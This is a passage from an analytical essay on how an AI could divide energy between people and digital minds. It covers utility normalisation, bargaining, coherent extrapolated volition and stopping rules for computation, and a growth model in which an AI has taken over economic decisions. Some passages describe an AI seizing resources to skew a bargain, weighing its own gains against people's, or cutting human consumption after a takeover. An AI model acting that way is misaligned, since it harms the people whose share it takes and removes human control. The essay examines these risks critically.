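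Suppose someone multiplies computation's utility by 10, so that it runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. This changes nothing about the digital minds or their choices.

| Rule | Human share, original scale | Human share, computation × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 25 | 0.25 |
| Concave, α = 1/2 | 31.0 | 8.1 |
| Nash, no-agreement point zero | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Concave, α = 2 | 35.3 | 66.9 |
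| Maximin | 38.2 | 90.5 |

The sum now gives more energy to computation, because each unit counts as ten times as productive there, while maximin gives more to people, because computation appears much better off. An engineer who wanted more hardware could therefore inflate computation's scores under the sum and deflate them under maximin.

### Equal range

The simplest way to put utilities on one scale is to give every party's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best outcome a score of 1. Karni and Weymark use this 0–1 scale and define strength of preference by probabilities. An outcome scores 0.5, for example, if the party considers it as good as a 50% chance of its best outcome and a 50% chance of its worst. A division that gives people 25 units scores 0.5 for them, because it is as good as a 50% chance of getting everything. The same division scores 0.75 for computation.

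On this scale, the equal-weight sum again gives people 25 units, because both utilities originally ran from 0 to 10. Multiplying computation's utility by 10 no longer changes the division, because the AI cancels that factor of 10 before adding.

Karni and Weymark justify equal weights with an impartiality axiom. Suppose two parties have opposite preferences between two lotteries, their preferences are equally strong on the 0–1 scale, and everyone else is indifferent. The axiom then requires the AI to be indifferent too. They prove that adding this axiom to Harsanyi's assumptions yields exactly the equal-weight sum of 0–1 utilities. But the axiom depends on their measure of preference strength, which they acknowledge doesn't follow from people's preferences alone. They adopt it as an ethical judgement that treats individuals as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they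 don't.

Equal range uses only the two ends of the scale. Suppose a group cares only whether people get at least half of the energy. Its score jumps from 0 to 1 at 50 units, and equal range counts that jump as heavily as computation's entire loss from giving up 100 units. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to this with a case about moral theories, where the mathematics is the same. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and she gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Equal range makes the lie as bad on the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so even at 1% credence in the second theory, Sophie has to tell the truth.

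### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a party's scores from their mean. This takes account of every option, not just the best and worst. You divide each party's utility by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Someone with an all-or-nothing preference then has less influence, because scores that are all at one end of the scale or the other have a large variance. For the group that wants people to get at least half, the jump is now 58% as large as computation's full range.

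If all divisions of the 100 units count equally, the variance of people's utility is 5.56 and the variance of computation's is 8.33. People's scores bunch together more, since most divisions leave them fairly well off, so normalising stretches their scale relative to computation's. Under the equal-weight sum, the human share is

$$x = 25 \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{computation})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{people})} = 25 \times \frac{8.33}{5.56} = 37.5$$

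One of their two main arguments for equalizing standard deviations is geometric. A party that gave every option the same score would have no influence on the decision, so you can measure a party's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. A party that scores two options 3 and 4 is close to indifferent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If another party scores them −4 and 1, its standard deviation is 2.5, so giving the two equal influence requires stretching the first party's scale fivefold relative to the second's. With ordinary straight-line distance, the distance from uniform scores is proportional to the standard deviation for any fixed number of options. Other definitions of distance give different scaling methods, and one of them gives equal range.

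Their other argument comes from voting theory. In it, nobody knows how much weight each party will have, and one party then gets slightly more. Equal say means that the extra weight improves the expected result by the same amount whichever party receives it, measured on that party's own normalised scale. They prove that only equal variance achieves this. If only how often the extra weight changes the decision matters, and not how much the party cares, the proof supports a different measure, the average gap between two randomly chosen options.

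That measure would give people 39.1 units. Another alternative that the three authors take seriously, the average distance from the median option, gives them 41.0. These differences are small, but two suggestions that the authors reject change the result much more. Equalising the distance from the average score to the best gives people 56.3 units, and equalising the distance from the worst score to the average gives them 14.1. The first favours parties with a few terrible options and the second favours parties with a few wonderful ones, and there seems to be no good reason to favour either.

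### Which options count

Variance depends on the set of options it is calculated over, so the AI has to know which options to include. Each row below uses the same two utility functions and the same stock of 100 units.

| Divisions included | Human share, equal range | Human share, equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| All, counted at equal steps of energy | 25 | 37.5 |
| All, counted at equal steps of people's utility | 25 | 26.7 |
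| Only those that give people 50 units or less | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| Only those that give people 50 units or more | 72.9 | 73.6 |

If the AI's designers rule out every division that gives people more than half, the equal-variance share drops from 37.5 to 18.8 units, although 37.5 is still on the list. A seemingly modest guaranteed minimum of 50 units instead raises the share to 73.6. So whoever draws up the list of options has considerable control over the result. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay about these methods, reports that the problem is general: unless one party dictates the result, no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is immune to either irrelevant options or lying.

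Someone who can design one of the parties can skew the division without lying. Suppose a company builds digital minds that care only about whether computation gets at least 99 of the 100 units. Both equal range and equal variance would then leave people with one unit.

The size of the stock raises a similar difficulty. The plain sum gives people only 25 units however large the stock is. Normalising gives them more as the stock grows only if the AI recalculates the scale. If it does so for a stock of 10,000 units, equal range gives people 2,500 and equal variance gives them 3,750. If it keeps the scale it worked out for 100 units, they get 25 or 37.5.

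Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue against normalising afresh for each decision, because this treats every decision as equally important to every party and can make the AI's choices cyclic. When there are only two options, each party's preferred option beats the other by the same normalised amount, so summing the utilities amounts to a majority vote. Three parties can then choose, by majority, A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would rather set the scale once, using the average variance across all the decisions the AI might face, weighted by how likely each decision seemed before any evidence came in.

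That avoids the circles, but the human share now depends on a probability that nobody knows how to check. Suppose the AI initially saw a 99% chance that it would divide 100 units and a 1% chance that it would divide 10,000. The large stock contributes so much variance that it dominates the average. People would get about 1,900 units if the stock turned out to be large, and all 100 if it turned out to be small. The three authors are proposing a standard for what is correct, not a procedure for reaching decisions, so they accept that their method may be hard to use. An AI that has to divide energy also needs a procedure.

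### Bargaining

Bargaining theorists derive a comparison of utilities from what the parties would agree to, rather than choosing a common scale in advance. In the 100-unit example, the Nash rule leaves people 33.3 units. Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities would give the same division if people's weight were 0.536 and computation's 0.464, so the bargain implies a rate of exchange between their utilities. Shapley (1969), in *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, based a method for solving games with many players on comparisons of this kind, implicit in the solution.

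Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, draws on an earlier result of Harsanyi's that, for any two-party bargain, utilities can be rescaled so that the Nash rule, the equal-weight sum and the rule that equalises gains all pick the same division. In the example, this rescaling multiplies computation's utility by 0.866. At 33.3 units, both parties then have a utility of 5.77, and the sum is at its maximum.

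He also proves that the Nash rule always gives each of two parties at least the smaller of what the other two rules would give it. In this example, the other two rules give people 25 and 38.2 units on the original scale, and 0.25 and 90.5 after the multiplication by 10. The Nash rule gives them 33.3 both times, which is between the other two results. No other rule that ignores changes of scale and responds smoothly to changes in the problem has this property. For three or more parties, no rule that ignores changes of scale has it, so the result is of little help to an AI that has to divide energy among several human societies and several kinds of digital mind.

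Rachmilevitch suggests reading scale invariance as a principle of justice, under which one party's share shouldn't depend on how intensely the other wants the resource. That way, nobody can take advantage of a partner who happens to want it less. Experiments have tested whether people find the Nash rule's divisions fair.

The problem with this method is that the split depends on the no-agreement point. If computation could keep $k$ units without an agreement and people would get nothing, the human share is $(100-k)/3$. Each extra unit that computation can seize reduces the human share by a third of a unit, and at $k = 90$ people get only 3.3 units. An AI that already controls the whole stock can make $k$ as large as it likes. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that weights based on bargaining come "perilously close" to might makes right. Such weights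 also give no guidance to someone who wants to help the vulnerable regardless of their bargaining power.

The designers could instead stipulate a fair no-agreement point, such as a coin toss for the whole stock. Each side's expected utility without agreement would then be 5, and the Nash rule would give people 36.9 units, no matter who controlled the hardware. This answers the objection about power, but only because the designers have decided that both sides deserve an equal chance, so the result is no longer a prediction of what real bargainers would accept.

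### The thermostat and the missing feelings

Shulman and Bostrom also raise two objections to methods that give every agent equal say. One is that a very simple system, such as a digital thermostat, might get the same weight as a complex mind. Suppose we replace the digital minds in the 100-unit example with an enormous heater whose thermostat always calls for more energy. If we describe this behaviour as a preference, the heater's utility function could be the same straight line. Equal range would then give the heater 75 units, and equal variance would give it 62.5.

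Normalisation is meant to set the scale between claimants after they have been chosen, so thermostats should never have been on the list of parties. Excluding them on these grounds works, but the approach works less well for the many possible minds between a thermostat and a person. An AI could give simpler minds a lower weight, but under equal range, just halving computation's weight would leave people all 100 units.

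The second objection is that these methods ignore how strongly anyone feels. Two minds that make identical choices get identical utility functions, even if one is mildly disappointed to lose an hour of running time and the other is in agony. The answer depends partly on the purpose of the common scale, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three. The scale might be meant to measure whose preferences really are stronger, in which case ignoring feelings is a serious fault. It might be a correction for fairness, so that a being with enormously strong preferences can't control every decision. Or there might be no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and the parties need an equitable way to agree.

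On the second aim, the method is meant to leave out intensity. This would stop a super-beneficiary, a being that gets far more well-being from each unit of energy than a human does, from claiming almost everything on that basis. People who think that well-being matters wherever it occurs will see this as rigging the scale in favour of humans. Choosing between equal say and felt intensity therefore partly means deciding whether such a being is entitled to a larger share.

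### Comparisons from psychology or from an observer

Harsanyi thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing utilities. If you have a spare ticket for a Mozart concert, you try to work out which friend would enjoy it most, and you don't regard the question as meaningless. He explained such judgements with an extended utility function:

$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)$$

$A_i$ is the person's situation, and $R_i$ lists the psychological characteristics that make her tastes different from other people's, including the effects of her genes, education and experience. The function $V$ represents the psychological laws that connect the two, and it is the same for everyone. We know little about $V$, so we make mistaken judgements, especially about people from very different backgrounds. Harsanyi argued that such judgements can still be meaningful.

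This answer works well for a town and the farmers next to it. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) point out that most people already agree a rich person can give up $100 more easily than a poor one. Digital minds are harder, because it isn't clear that the laws of human psychology apply to them. Even among humans, Harsanyi admitted that he might be unable to tell whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves. He took comfort that few public decisions depend on such cases, but a decision about how to divide energy between people and an unfamiliar kind of mind would depend on one.

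In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes a more definite unit, the smallest increase in happiness that someone can perceive. He takes the idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Two people's gains are equal if they contain the same number of these steps. Unlike equal range, this method allows capacities to differ, so one party can count as having more at stake. It would also reward anyone who built minds with finer perception. If people and digital minds started with the same number of steps between their worst and best outcomes, and a designer then gave the digital minds ten times as many, the human share under the equal-weight sum would fall from 25 units to 0.25.

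An observer can also make the comparison. An observer who thinks people should get 40 of the 100 units has implicitly put a weight of about 0.56 on people's utility and 0.44 on computation's. Karni and Weymark discuss this approach, in which an observer's choices reveal how she converts one party's utility into another's. They note that the weights still depend on which utility functions she starts with, so she has to state the weights and the functions together.

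An observer can at least test her judgement on other cases. With the same weights and a stock of 10,000 units, people would still get only 40. If that seems wrong to her, either her weights or the two utility functions don't express what she believes, and she can revise them before the AI acts. But somebody has to choose the observer. If the AI fills the role itself, it decides how much its own gains count against people's. A human observer may never have met the minds whose gains she is weighing.

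In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley suggests letting an AI treat some comparisons between competing objectives as uncertain, instead of giving it a single exact rate between them. Where the application allows, the AI could ask for human supervision. If observers agreed only that people's weight should be between 0.5 and 0.6, the AI could rule out leaving people fewer than 25 units or more than about 56, because some other division would score higher at every weight in that range. It would then have to ask people to choose from the remaining divisions.

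## Coherent extrapolated volition and the cost of working out human wishes

If an AI asks people how to divide resources, their answers will reflect what they know now. They might vote against a data centre without realising that it would lead to a new treatment, or vote for one without foreseeing the blackouts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should instead do what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, wherever those wishes agree. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would base the division on what it works out people would want, rather than on a human share fixed in advance. Ten years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom still presented CEV as a major option in his book *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014).

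Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. If you know it's in box B, giving him box A doesn't help him. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, and the AI should take that hope into account. It should also predict how people would change through living and arguing with one another. Hibbard's simulated raters, by contrast, judge the future with the values they hold today.

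### Whose wishes count

The AI starts with everyone alive today, and its programmers get no extra votes. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives everyone equal weight, including young children and tribes that have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals and the dead, but the people it counts can choose to protect or include others. As in Hibbard's design, digital minds that don't exist yet would have a claim only if existing people gave them one.

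The argument for this boundary is partly political. Living people can object to the project or withdraw their support, and "everyone alive" is a simple rule to agree on. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that someone rich might want weights to follow current influence, and that a parent of many children might want future generations to count. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

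### When wishes conflict

Yudkowsky wants the AI to consider how strong and settled people's preferences are, rather than take a simple majority vote. A strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one among 60%. If the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority would have to care more than six times as much to outweigh the majority. He gives no formula, and any formula would require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, so extrapolation doesn't remove the problem of interpersonal comparison.

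Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If 70% of people would favour building data centres on a region's farmland and 30% would strongly oppose it, the AI might leave the farms alone. This rule favours existing uses of land and energy. But in the same essay he decides that it might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct, and he no longer treats it as a fixed part of the starting design.

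When people's wishes differ, the AI shouldn't force an answer. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want protection from a destructive AI, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should provide the protection and leave the toppings to them. Energy is harder to leave to individual choice, because a unit that runs a data centre can't also heat a house. Suppose everyone would want people to keep at least 30 of 100 units of energy but would disagree about the other 70. The AI could hold the 70 units until people decide, but nobody would benefit from them in the meantime. The Arbital commenter expects such conflicts to be common, because many people have preferences about the world beyond their own lives, and acting on any of these preferences takes resources.

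Bargaining could settle the disagreement, but the starting point can be dangerous. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one proposal, which gives each party a random chance of becoming dictator if they don't agree. Suppose 1% of people would use that power to create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, and the other 99% would create a future worth +1. The expected value without an agreement is

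$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

The majority would do better to give the 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise to do no harm, an outcome worth 0 to the majority. Tossing a coin for all the resources is the same kind of no-agreement point, so it is reasonable only if neither side would use the resources to hurt the other.

A selfish majority could be just as dangerous. Yudkowsky imagines one that lets anyone with computing power use it however they like, including to create innocent minds and torture them. He refuses to write a ban into the program, because the programmers would then be deciding for humanity. He would, however, consider a "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome and can only approve or stop it. Arbital suggests a vote by extrapolated versions of the project's contributors. If they reject the result, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes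 that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. This would protect digital minds only if the contributors, on reflection, cared about them.

### When to stop extrapolating

Yudkowsky doesn't set a computing budget, but researchers in metareasoning, the study of how to decide what to think about and for how long, have a rule for this. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues describe an agent that gathers evidence about its options by running simulations, and stops when more computation would cost more than it gains. Suppose the AI spends $c$ units of energy on extrapolation, and errors about people's wishes then cost people the equivalent of $L/\sqrt{c}$ units. The total cost is

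$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{c}} + c$$

Here $L$ represents the stakes. The square root is a common pattern when an estimate averages random samples, where four times as many samples halve the typical error. The total is lowest where one more unit removes exactly one unit of loss:

$$\frac{L}{2c^{3/2}} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \left(\frac{L}{2}\right)^{2/3}$$

With $L = 16$, the AI should spend 4 units on computation. The fourth unit reduces the loss by about 1.24, but a fifth would reduce it by only 0.84. With $L = 128$, it should spend 16 units, which is four times as much computation for stakes eight times as high.

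Value learning can therefore take a smaller share of resources as the stock grows. If a stock of 100 units has stakes of 16, extrapolation takes 4% of it. If a stock of 10,000 has stakes of 1,600, extrapolation takes about 86 units, or less than 1%.

Hay and colleagues also prove that the expected number of computations can't exceed the expected benefit of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing everyone's wishes exactly would improve the division by 20 units on average, and each computation costs one unit, the AI should expect to run at most 20. In some problems it may still run far more on a given occasion, because new evidence can keep cancelling out the old.

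Looking only one step ahead can make the AI stop too early. Suppose its best division is worth 50 units now, would still be worth 50 after one or two more computations, and would be worth 56 after three. If each computation uses resources worth one unit, the first seems wasteful, but doing all three gives a net value of 53. *Learning When to Think* (2026) therefore compares stopping with the best possible continuation. But finding that continuation also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports a proof that deciding optimally how to reason is harder than reasoning optimally, although some planning of this kind can still be better than none.

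*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) points out that if a system's objective favours longer responses for their own sake, continuing can seem worthwhile even after the expected gain in accuracy has become small. An AI with such an objective would take more energy to extrapolate human wishes than people's interests justify.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same trade-off to how an AI chooses a method for making decisions. An AI could follow an existing rule, which takes little computation, or simulate a negotiation between everyone affected, which takes more but can handle unusual cases. The researchers tested four language models on 120 easy and 120 hard cases. In the hard cases, helping everyone meant breaking a familiar rule, for example by opening a protected file that belonged to a colleague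 nobody could reach. Models told to follow rules used few tokens (the units of text that language models produce) but often failed the hard cases. Models told to simulate bargaining were almost always right but used the most tokens, and models told to choose between the methods fell in between. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and based them on the ideal bargain, so the test probably favoured the bargaining method.

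The formula for choosing a method takes the expected product of everyone's gains, as in the Nash rule, and subtracts the amount of computing the method uses. This makes the choice depend on the scale of each party's utility, a problem the Nash rule avoids. Suppose rule-following gives a product of 10 and uses 1 unit of computing, while simulated bargaining gives 12 and uses 5. The formula favors rule-following, 9 to 7. If someone multiplies one party's utility by 10, the products become 100 and 120, and the formula favors bargaining, 115 to 99. The AI then uses five times as much computing, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

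### How many people, and how far ahead

An AI with a fixed computing budget also has to decide what to spend it on. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, a workshop paper, distinguish moral breadth, which is how many beings and relationships an agent considers, from moral depth, which is how thoroughly it reasons about them. In their mathematics, breadth $b$ is the number of separately represented parties plus the number of links between them, and depth $H$ is the number of time steps the agent looks ahead. They use the cost formula

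$$\text{Cost} = \alpha b + \beta b H^p \qquad (\alpha, \beta > 0,\ p \geq 1)$$

With a budget of 100, $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $p = 2$, an agent can look three steps ahead at a breadth of 10, two at 20 and one at 50. Four groups that all affect one another have a breadth of 10, counting the four groups and the six links between them.

In one example, a moderator of an online network can sanction only two extremists, or also sanction the person who connects them to moderate users. Sanctioning all three scores better over two steps (−0.088 against −0.297) but worse in the long run (−0.955 against −0.634), because resentment spreads through the connector's links. A moderator who treats the three as a single group will make the mistake of sanctioning them all even when looking far ahead, because sanctioning only the extremists is no longer an option.

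The paper proves that the computation required must grow at least in proportion to breadth, and that simulating one course of events takes computation proportional to breadth times depth. It assumes the full formula for computation and derives the trade-off from it by algebra. The formula omits the work of searching through possible plans, which can grow exponentially. In the model, an agent with a coarse picture of society can also predict events as accurately as if it knew every detail, though the model counts only the computation needed for the coarse picture. Real agents would probably lose more by grouping people together than the model implies.

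Kanwal and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the correct values, whereas CEV also has to find them. Treating a region as a single party saves computation but disadvantages people whose wishes differ from their neighbours'. The stopping rule can have the same effect. Because it minimises the total loss, and misunderstanding a small community adds little to that total, the AI may stop before it understands that community.

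### Estimating the stakes before knowing the values

The stopping rule needs a figure for $L$, but how much people would lose from a mistake depends on what they value, which the AI is trying to find out. A rough estimate may be enough. If $L$ is equally likely to be 16 or 128, the AI can use the average, 72, and spend about 10.9 units. Its expected total cost is then 32.7, compared with 30 if it could learn the true $L$ before choosing how much to spend.

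This works only if the AI has considered the right possibilities. Hay and colleagues' method starts from probabilities for how good each option might be. If those probabilities leave out what a river means to the people who live beside it, the AI might estimate $L$ at 16 when it is really 128. It would then stop after 4 units of computation, and the total loss, counting the computation used, would be 68 instead of 48. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. More computation also doesn't reduce some errors. If a bias in the model always leaves people another 30 units worse off, the AI still stops at the same point.

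How much people lose when the AI uses energy for computing also depends on their values. The example assumes that they lose one unit of benefit for each unit of energy, but during a winter shortage they might lose eight. With $L = 16$, the AI should then use only one unit of energy on extrapolation, and it can't work this out without knowing how much people mind the cold.

One reply is to limit what the AI does with its answer. Yudkowsky suggests that it give "emergency first aid", help that nearly everyone would want, and not make humanity's other decisions. When people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, an early version should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely. If these limits reduced the stakes from 128 to 16, the AI would need only a quarter as much computing. It could also make small, reversible changes first and revise its estimate of the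 stakes as people responded.

### Simulations that might be people

Predicting what someone would want after years of reflection could require a very detailed model of that person's mind. If the model had experiences, the AI would be creating people to study them. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss how to assess whether and when an AI has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. The same question applies to these models. They would exist only to provide information, unlike the digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, which might be worth running for their own sake.

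Yudkowsky's main reply is that predicting a person doesn't always require copying them. People imagine what their friends would say without creating new people in their heads. The AI also needs to know what humanity as a whole would want, which may be easier to predict than any individual's choice. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. By the usual sampling formula, a random sample of about 2,650 people would give that precision, so the AI wouldn't need a detailed model of everyone alive. It would still need to predict the sampled people accurately, because a larger sample doesn't correct a mistake the AI makes about everyone.

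If detailed models had moral status, the stopping rule could include the harm to them. With $L = 128$, a harm of 7 per unit of computing would raise the cost per unit from 1 to 8, and the AI would stop at 4 units instead of 16. But this rule allows the AI to harm simulated people whenever the information is valuable enough. Anyone who rejects that trade could instead forbid simulations above a certain level of detail. If the limit were 10 units, the total cost would rise only from 48 to about 50.5, so a ban might add little to the total cost even when the stakes are high.

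Deciding where to set the limit is harder. Yudkowsky concedes that forbidding sentient simulations could bias the extrapolation or prevent it from starting. Such a ban could also stop the AI from predicting what people would decide about particular moral questions, including which simulations count as sentient. The AI could use a crude extrapolation to predict whether people would permit a more detailed one, though a crude model might be least reliable on a question that few people have considered. It could also ask living people, but they might reasonably refuse until they understood more about which simulations can suffer.

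## A growth model in which an AI chooses between human consumption and more computing

An AI that uses energy to extrapolate people's wishes gets an answer and nothing else. If it invests the energy in computing instead, the new hardware can produce more of everything later, including more hardware. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model an economy in which an AI has taken over the main decisions. The AI divides output between human consumption and new capital, which includes computing hardware, robots and other machines:

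$$\dot K = Y - C - \delta K$$

$Y$ is output, $C$ is human consumption, $K$ is the stock of capital, $\dot K$ is its growth, and $\delta$ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Output that humans don't consume is invested. The AI's objective counts only human consumption, so hardware matters only as a means to it.

### Why output becomes proportional to capital

Production in the model needs hardware, which does physical work, and software, which directs it. The two are complements, since a robot is no use without instructions. Leaving out human physical labour, output is

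$$Y = F\big(\alpha K,\; A(hN + \psi\chi K)\big)$$

The first input, $\alpha K$, is hardware. The second is mental work. People supply $hN$ of it, where $N$ is their number and $h$ is their average skill, and computing $\chi K$ running algorithms of efficiency $\psi$ supplies the rest. The technology level $A$ multiplies both.

Once computers can do every mental task, human thinking simply adds to theirs. As capital accumulates, the human contribution becomes negligible, and both inputs then depend on capital. Doubling the capital doubles both the machines and the thinking that directs them, so output doubles too:

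$$Y \approx aK$$

where $a$ is a constant. If some mental tasks still need people, extra machines eventually have to wait for human decisions, and growth depends on technology that makes those people more productive. Growiec and Prettner put growth at 1.75% a year in that case. With full automation they expect something like the historical growth of computing power, 20% to 30% a year. They think growth that fast requires an AI takeover, because management and politics are also mental tasks, and slow human decisions would hold up everything else.

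The proportionality also requires energy never to run short, which the two economists assume. This assumption is a problem for anyone deciding how to divide energy, and it fits poorly with their own warning that a misaligned AI could deprive people of a finite energy supply. If energy were scarce, each new unit of capital would add less output than the last. An AI that discounted the future at 2% a year, and whose capital wore out at 5% a year, would stop expanding once another unit of capital added only 7% of its own value to yearly output. People could then consume all output except what was needed to replace worn-out capital.

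### Three objectives and a general formula

The paper considers three objectives for the AI, named after Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and John Rawls.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | μ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benthamite | $N_0\int e^{(n-\rho)t}\,u(C)\,M\,dt$ | 1 | 1 |
| Millian | $\int e^{-\rho t}\,u(C)\,M\,dt$ | 1 | 0 |
| Rawlsian | $\int e^{-\rho t}\,u(\min\{c_1,\dots,c_N\})\,M\,dt$ | −∞ | 0 |

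The function $u$ converts consumption into utility, $\rho$ is the rate at which the AI discounts the future, and $M$ is the probability that humanity has survived until time $t$. The population starts at $N_0$ and grows at rate $n$, and $c_i$ is what person $i$ consumes. All three are special cases of one formula:

$$\max \int_0^\infty N^{\nu} e^{-\rho t}\, u\!\left(\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^{\mu}\Big]^{1/\mu}\right) M\, dt$$

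The parameter $\nu$ sets how much the number of people counts. A Benthamite AI that controlled the population might create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. A Millian AI would prefer a small population and, according to the paper, might achieve it by anything from birth control to killing.

The other parameter, $\mu$, sets how much inequality matters, with lower values giving more weight to the poor. Suppose two people share 10 units. At $\mu = -1$, an equal split scores 2.5, and a split of 8 and 2 scores 1.6. At $\mu = 1$, only the total matters, so giving one person everything scores the same as an equal split. This gives less weight to equality than the "average utility" the paper uses to describe the Millian case, because an AI that averaged each person's own utility would prefer the equal split if extra units did people less and less good.

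### How much risk the growth is worth

The paper's calculations don't produce a split between consumption and investment, and its authors say the framework isn't suitable for computing the best rate of growth. They ask instead how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for an AI takeover that speeds up growth. Their planner has the utility function

$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\theta}-1}{1-\theta}$$

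which becomes $\log C$ at $\theta = 1$. This is α-fairness with moments in time in place of parties. The curvature $\theta$ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The authors measure consumption in multiples of subsistence and count extinction as zero utility.

In the baseline, $\theta$ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and the takeover raises growth to 30% a year. The planner accepts the takeover only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts only if it is at least 196 years away. If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts.

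These results depend heavily on the curvature of utility, $\theta$. With the other numbers unchanged, the planner would accept any risk of immediate extinction short of certainty at $\theta = 0.7$, a risk of up to about 45% at $\theta = 1$, and up to about 0.001% at $\theta = 2$. Curvature matters this much because utility has a ceiling whenever $\theta$ is above 1. At $\theta = 1.5$ the ceiling is 2, and people are already so close to it that ordinary growth provides 99.72% of the welfare that the much faster growth would. At $\theta = 1$ there is no ceiling, but people still have so much to lose that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

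Growiec and Prettner base their preferred curvature on studies of how individuals respond to risk and spread their spending over time. They caution that the same number doesn't obviously describe how much extinction risk humanity ought to accept.

### From 6% to 46% of output

The same curvature affects how much an AI should let people consume. The figures from here on are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose that each year a unit of capital produces 0.35 units of output and 5% of capital wears out. The AI has the Millian objective and discounts the future at 2% a year, and there is no risk of extinction.

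If the AI invests one unit instead of giving it to people, it earns a net return of $a - \delta = 0.30$ a year. But people will be richer when they get the proceeds, so each unit will do them less good. If consumption grows at rate $g$, the value of an extra unit falls at rate $\theta g$, and discounting takes off another $\rho$. On the best path these losses exactly cancel the return, which is the standard condition for optimal saving:

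$$\theta g + \rho = a - \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{0.35 - 0.05 - 0.02}{\theta} = \frac{0.28}{\theta}$$

Angeletos, in *14.05 Lecture Notes*, describes the same relationship, in which the best growth of consumption depends on the return to capital, the discount rate and people's willingness to shift consumption over time. Capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption. If it grew more slowly it would eventually run out, and if it grew faster the AI would be piling up machines whose output never reached anyone. Since capital grows at $a - \delta - C/K$, the human share is

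$$\frac{C}{Y} = \frac{a - \delta - g}{a}$$

With $\theta = 2$, growth is 14% and people consume $0.16/0.35$, or about 46%, of output. With $\theta = 1$, growth is 28% and they consume $0.02/0.35$, or about 6%. Wendner's *Optimal Control* gives a saving rate of $(a-\rho)/a$ for the logarithmic case, $\theta = 1$, which confirms the 6% figure.

| Curvature | Human share of output | Growth per year | Years below the no-growth plan |
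|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 28% | 9.7 |
| 1.5 | 32.4% | 18.7% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 45.7% | 14% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 65.7% | 7% | 3.8 |
| No growth | 85.7% | 0% | – |

The last column shows how long people would consume less than if the AI only replaced worn-out capital. At this rate of return that period is short, but the early years could be very hard. If people had consumed three quarters of the same output before the takeover, the logarithmic AI would immediately cut their consumption by 92%. Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem by starting consumption at today's level in every scenario. In a real economy the cut could push people below subsistence. The formula for optimal saving doesn't prevent that, so the designers would have to add a minimum level of consumption.

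Switching to the paper's Rawlsian objective wouldn't help. With a fixed population of $N$ identical people, the AI gives everyone the same amount, $C/N$, and maximises

$$\int e^{-\rho t}\, u(C/N)\, dt$$

Dividing consumption by a constant doesn't change the best path. In the logarithmic case, it subtracts $\log N$ from utility at every moment. People therefore still get 46% or 6% of output, though now in equal shares. The rule protects the poorest person alive at each moment, but it adds up utility over time exactly as the Millian objective does, so it still allows low consumption for everyone in one year if that raises consumption enough later.

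### Discounting

The AI in this example counts utility a year from now about 2% less than utility today. Many philosophers and economists think that is wrong. Frank Ramsey, who founded the theory of optimal saving in 1928, called this "ethically indefensible". Henry Sidgwick had already argued that when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness, and John Rawls also saw no reason to give weight to mere position in time.

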